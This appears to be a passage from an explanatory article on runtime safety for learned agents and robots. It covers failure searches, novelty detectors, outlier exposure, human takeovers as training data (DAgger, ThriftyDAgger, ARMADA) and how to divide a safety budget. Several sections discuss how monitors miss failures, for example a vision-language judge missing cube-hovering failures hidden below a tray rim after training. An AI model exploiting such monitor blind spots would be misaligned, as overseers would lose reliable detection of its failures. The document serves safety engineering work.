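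*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of the effect. A simulated robot arm had to put a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model judged from an image whether it had succeeded. In a typical failure, the arm hovered, holding the cube above the tray floor without letting go. The arm trained only on successes that the simulator had confirmed, so its training did not reward fooling the model.

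Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Hovers that the model misclassified as successes fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of runs, but the share of hovers it missed rose from 31% to 50%. A larger share of the remaining hovers were below the tray's rim, which hides the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the model missed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

With the old miss rate of 31%, the formula predicts that undetected hovers would have fallen to about 0.5% of runs. The training still made the whole system safer, but by less than that. The evidence comes from one task, one camera position and one judging model, and part of the rise in the miss rate came from the way Guan and colleagues refitted the policy rather than from selecting successes.

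Dependence can also help. If search and repair remove failures that look ordinary, the remaining ones are more unusual, and a novelty detector will catch a larger share of them. Developers can aim for this by rewarding the search method for finding failures that the detector misses. With a fallback that works 95% of the time, an undetected failure adds 20 times as much to the final failure rate as a detected one.

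Another option is to combine detectors that fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that layers of protection with exactly the same failure modes protect no better than one layer. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that, in tests on camera-based aircraft landing, combining different kinds of monitor gave nearly the sum of their separate gains. On deliberately corrupted images, however, one of the monitors added almost nothing to the novelty detector.

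### Training detectors on outliers

A search produces strange situations, and developers can use them to train the detector. The classic version of this idea is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested on images and text. They trained a classifier to name ordinary inputs correctly and to be maximally unsure about a large collection of unrelated ones. For a classifier that gives probability f_c(x) to option c, the training minimizes

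average of −log f_y(x) over ordinary inputs + λ · average of H(x′) over outliers

where y is the correct answer, λ sets the weight of the outliers, and H(x′) = −(1/K) Σ log f_c(x′) over all K options. With ten options, H is 4.2 if the classifier gives one option 91% and the others 1% each, and it reaches its minimum of 2.3 when every option gets 10%. After training, low confidence is a better sign that an input is new.

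For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photos, the outliers used in training came from a huge collection of web images, and the new images used for testing came from other sources. At a threshold that caught 95% of the new images, the false-alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rate was still 38.5%, down from 62.7%. Outlier exposure also reduced the tendency of density models to assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photos they were trained on.

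Detection depended on the kind of outlier used in training. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and detected other new images no better than before. By contrast, a house-number classifier trained with varied natural photos as outliers could also detect emojis. A detector trained on 10,000 near-copies of one failure from a search could memorize that failure and get no better at detecting other new situations.

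Agents can use generated outliers too. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, join generation, detection and repair in one loop:

1. They train the agent in an ordinary simulator with several critics, which are networks that predict future reward. They also give the critics data from a simulator with a wider range of conditions, and penalize each critic for fitting that data well. The critics therefore tend to agree in ordinary conditions and disagree in unusual ones.
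2. They measure the critics' disagreement on a limited set of recordings from the place where the agent will work.
3. If the disagreement is above a threshold, they add the wider conditions to the ordinary training data, widen the simulator further, retrain and measure again.
4. They deploy the agent once the disagreement falls below the threshold.

The method avoids testing an unready policy on real hardware. But a situation that occurs once in 100,000 runs will probably be missing from the recordings, so the final check mainly shows that the agent is ready for ordinary conditions in the new place.

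Developers can try to get more failures from language-model agents by editing recorded ones. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dream2Discern* by changing an action or a tool's response in recorded runs and letting the agents continue. Of the runs that had originally failed, 85.7% now succeeded, so developers cannot reuse the old label without running the task again. Adding the edited runs to a detector's training data also made its predictions on other runs slightly worse.

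*Dream2Discern* instead creates difficult examples inside the detector, a language model that reads the record of a run so far and estimates whether the task will fail. Each training step first finds a small change to the detector's weights that makes its predictions worse on a batch of recorded runs, then trains the detector to predict the correct outcomes with that change in place. After training, the detector runs without any such change.

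The version built on Qwen3-8B classified 91.5% of runs correctly on one benchmark and 87.5% on a second, whose test runs came from kinds of incident absent from training. On the second benchmark, the smaller 4B version reached 90.3%, compared with 79.2% for the best earlier detector. Much of this advantage remained in a comparison without the difficult examples, where the same detectors scored between 0.6 points higher and 5.6 points lower than with them.

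Failures are common in these benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence about rare ones. When set to catch 95% of failures on the first benchmark, the 8B detector raised false alarms in 32% of successful runs. *Dream2Discern* makes better use of recorded failures but adds no new situations, so finding unrecorded kinds of failure still requires a search.

### Turning alarms into tests

Developers can use alarms from real use to decide where to search for failures. The earlier detector raised about 100,000 alarms in ten million situations and caught 95 of the 100 new ones. Reviewing 1,000 of those alarms at random would reveal about one new situation, whereas reviewing 1,000 random situations would have only about a 1% chance of revealing one. Developers can then use a simulator to recreate each new situation they find, vary it and test the agent on the variations.

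But reviewing alarms won't lead the developers to the five new situations that the detector missed. If they build all their new tests from alarms, the search will miss the same kinds of situations as the detector. They should therefore also review some runs that raised no alarm.

A novelty score can also guide exploration. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) uses the random-network score from novelty detection as a reward, so that an agent seeks states unlike those it has visited. In a failure search, such a reward could stop the learner from producing the same collision repeatedly.

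A well-known problem with novelty rewards is that random noise always looks new. An agent in a maze that finds a television showing static, for example, can earn rewards forever by watching it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains the problem as a failure to distinguish randomness from uncertainty that more data would reduce. A search for failures in a driving simulator might similarly spend its runs on new patterns of falling snow.

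According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in the early 1990s and proposed rewarding the agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself. The agent earns 8 if its error in an unfamiliar corridor falls from 10 to 2 over several visits, and nothing if its error at the television stays at 10.

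Later researchers tried to ignore whatever the agent could not affect, but an agent with a remote control for the television still got stuck watching it. The random-network score was meant to prevent this, because the network's output for any given image is fixed. But in a test in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), where the agent could look at new static at any time, the score was highest for the static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* returns to rewarding the agent for progress in learning.

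As an additional safeguard, a failure search can require evidence of danger as well as novelty. If the learner gets the novelty bonus only when the agent fails or nearly fails, it gets no bonus for finding snow that is unfamiliar but harmless.

### Turning takeovers into training data

When a person takes over after an alarm, the correction shows the agent what it should have done in a situation that its original demonstrations may not have covered. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces this approach to DAgger, in which an expert gives the right action for states that the learner has reached. In a later version, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and decides when to take over.

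In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot decides when to ask a person for help. It measures novelty by how much several copies of its policy disagree, and risk by the estimated chance that it will not complete the task. If either score passes its threshold, a person takes over until the robot's proposed actions resemble the person's and the estimated risk is low. The robot then trains on the corrections.

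The supervisor sets a budget for requests. If the budget is 1% of steps, the program sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores seen so far. Hoque and colleagues suggest a larger budget during training than in deployment, because the robot is usually better by the time it is deployed.

The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to place a ring over a cylinder. The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded without help.

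| Method | Successes in 100 trials | Human actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 24 | none |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 35 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 8 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 44 |

ThriftyDAgger outperformed HG-DAgger partly because it used more than twice as many human actions per episode. But quantity alone does not explain the results, since the version without novelty also used more human actions than HG-DAgger and did worse. Demonstrations were also less useful than a similar amount of corrections. The robot trained only on demonstrations received enough extra ones to roughly match the corrections that the other methods collected.

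With several robots, the detector also frees people from constant watching. In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), robots work in parallel and join a queue for help when a detector raises an alarm. The detector compares the policy's internal features over the whole run with those from human demonstrations. Its balanced accuracy was nearly 95% on four real tasks, including folding a towel and pouring marbles. If a robot knocks over the marbles, it moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene, so that the correction starts from a state the policy can reach. Yu and colleagues report that the success rate rose more than fourfold and interventions fell by more than half, relative to earlier systems that needed full-time supervision.

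Corrections are not always right. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that when eight people supervised simulated robots, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Its method therefore uses corrections as loose guidance instead of copying them exactly. *Learning from Failure* (2026) generates corrections automatically from failed runs, but this worked mainly on failures close to success. The method also used some frames from runs that nobody could have rescued, because its checks did not always detect such runs.

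A larger problem is that the takeovers used for retraining come only from situations the detector flags. Suppose the detector catches 90 of the robot's 100 failures in a million runs, and the fallback prevents 95% of those it catches. If retraining removes 80% of the failures the detector catches and none of those it misses, the robot's own failures fall by 72%, from 100 to 28. The detector now catches only 18 of those 28, so the final failure rate falls by only a quarter, from 14.5 to 10.9 in a million. Unless the corrections transfer to failures that raise no alarm, learning from takeovers creates the dependence between robot failures and detector misses that makes the product formula too optimistic.

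Frequent retraining also conflicts with testing. Most methods update the robot after collecting a batch of corrections, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes one that updates it after every episode with a takeover. This may stop a robot from repeating a mistake all day, but each update changes the agent, so earlier safety evidence may no longer apply. Where failures are serious, developers can collect corrections continuously but update the robot less often, leaving time to test each new version before release.

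### How repair can weaken detection

Training an agent on strange inputs can make other strange inputs look familiar. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of altering training images to make classifiers more robust. One of them, Mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the error on corrupted images from 50.0% to 48.0%. But it also reduced the chance that a new image got a higher novelty score than an ordinary one, from 77.7% to 71.7%.

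Fewer alarms are good if the agent can now handle the situations that used to trigger them. If the warehouse robot has learned to drive on shiny floors, it should stop raising alarms about them. But the detector may fail to distinguish a flooded floor from a shiny one and raise no alarm, even though the robot has never learned what to do in deep water.

The trade-off between robustness and detection is avoidable in at least some cases. PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and other intricate pictures, reduced the error on corrupted images to 30.5% and raised the detection score to 89.3%. AugMix improved both robustness and detection on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it made classification more robust and detection worse. Developers therefore have to measure how each repair affects their own detector.

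Repair also leaves fewer failures for training a detector. A batch of 50,000 test runs provides about 500 failures at a failure rate of 1 in 100, but only about five at 1 in 10,000. Developers can add failures from older versions of the agent, as Uesato and colleagues did for their failure predictor, but the remaining failures can differ from the old ones, as Guan and colleagues' hovering cubes show.

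The shortage of failures also makes it hard to check the detector after a repair. If the robot fails 10 times in a million runs and the detector catches nine of those failures, its true detection rate could be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. A failure search can supply more failures for this check, provided testers reweight them to match real use.

### Dividing the budget

The best way to spend additional money depends on how well the detector catches the remaining failures. Suppose the robot by itself fails 10 times in a million runs, the fallback handles 95% of detections, and the company plans 100 million runs. For the same price, the company can cut the robot's own failures by 20%, raise the detection rate by 3 percentage points, or raise the fallback's success rate by 3 points. The table shows how many failures each option would prevent.

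| Option | If the detector catches 90% | If it catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| More search and repair | 29 | 143 |
| Better detector | 29 | 29 |
| Better fallback | 27 | 9 |
| Expected failures without any of these | 145 | 715 |

At 90%, the three options are almost equally good. At 30%, search and repair prevents five times as many failures as the better detector and 16 times as many as the better fallback. This assumes that the repairs remove the same fraction of detected and undetected failures. A company that relied on the detector's results from before the repairs could easily choose the wrong option.

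Detection can also reduce a system's useful operation. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) recommends separately measuring how much a monitor improves safety, how much hazard remains and how much useful operation is lost. In the landing tests, checking the operating conditions and adding a novelty detector reduced the hazard score from 0.202 to 0.127, with an availability loss of 0.275. Part of this loss came from rejecting images that the landing system could have handled.

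The right division of the budget also changes as the agent matures. No experiment has compared whole budgets, so the table below is a judgement based on what each step needs in order to work.

| Stage | Largest share of the budget | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Repair, mainly through varied training | Random tests still find plenty of failures, and each large change to the agent would require a new detector |
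| Before release | Search | Random tests now find little, and failures in a simulator hurt nobody |
| Supervised trial | Detection and fallback | Real alarms and takeovers become available while people are close enough to prevent harm |
| Large-scale use | Fallback capacity and review of records | New situations keep arriving, and one event can affect the whole fleet, as in the San Francisco blackout |

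The cost of a failure determines how large the budget should be and how much of it developers should spend before release. At 1.5 failures per million runs, ten million runs produce about 15 failures. If each costs $100 in broken goods, the total is about $1,500, which would not pay for a day of an engineering team's time. If each costs $1 million, a project that halves the failure rate is worth about $7.5 million.

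When failures do little harm and can be reversed, developers can release early and learn from takeovers. *Mulligan* (2026) describes robots that deliberately practised where their policy was weak, with an operator ready to help. People and robots together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes, and in some of the failures an object was knocked off a table and out of the robot's reach. A 2% failure rate would be unacceptable for a car near pedestrians, so its developers should spend more of their budget on searching for failures before release and on a fallback that works without waiting for a person.

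### Records to return to the search

Records from use are most valuable when they show something that the developers' own tests and detector have missed. A reasonable order of priority is:

1. Near misses without an alarm. They point to failures that repair and detection have both left in place, and they are usually more common than the failures themselves.
2. Takeovers. Developers can replay the situation in a simulator without the person's help, to learn whether the robot would really have failed.
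3. Other alarms. There may be too many to review, so developers can group similar ones and examine a few from each group.
4. Random runs in which nothing seemed to happen. They are the only check on near misses that no sensor or person noticed.

*Physical AI* (2026) recommends that takeover records separate the periods before, during and after human control. The records should also include what triggered the takeover, what the robot proposed to do, what it did and how the run ended. Without a record of the proposed action, a rescued run looks like a success of the policy. The survey also distinguishes between a person pulling the robot back from danger and a person showing it how to finish the task, since only the second demonstrates a solution.

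The number of takeovers is a poor measure of progress. It falls if the robot improves, but also if the detector misses more or supervisors become less attentive. Developers should read it alongside the number of failures and near misses, and note the software version for each.

They should also record how likely each run was to be selected for review. Suppose reviewers examine 1% of 100,000 alarms and one in 10,000 of the other 9.9 million runs. Each dangerous situation they find then represents about 100 such situations if it came from the alarms, or about 10,000 if it came from the runs without alarms.
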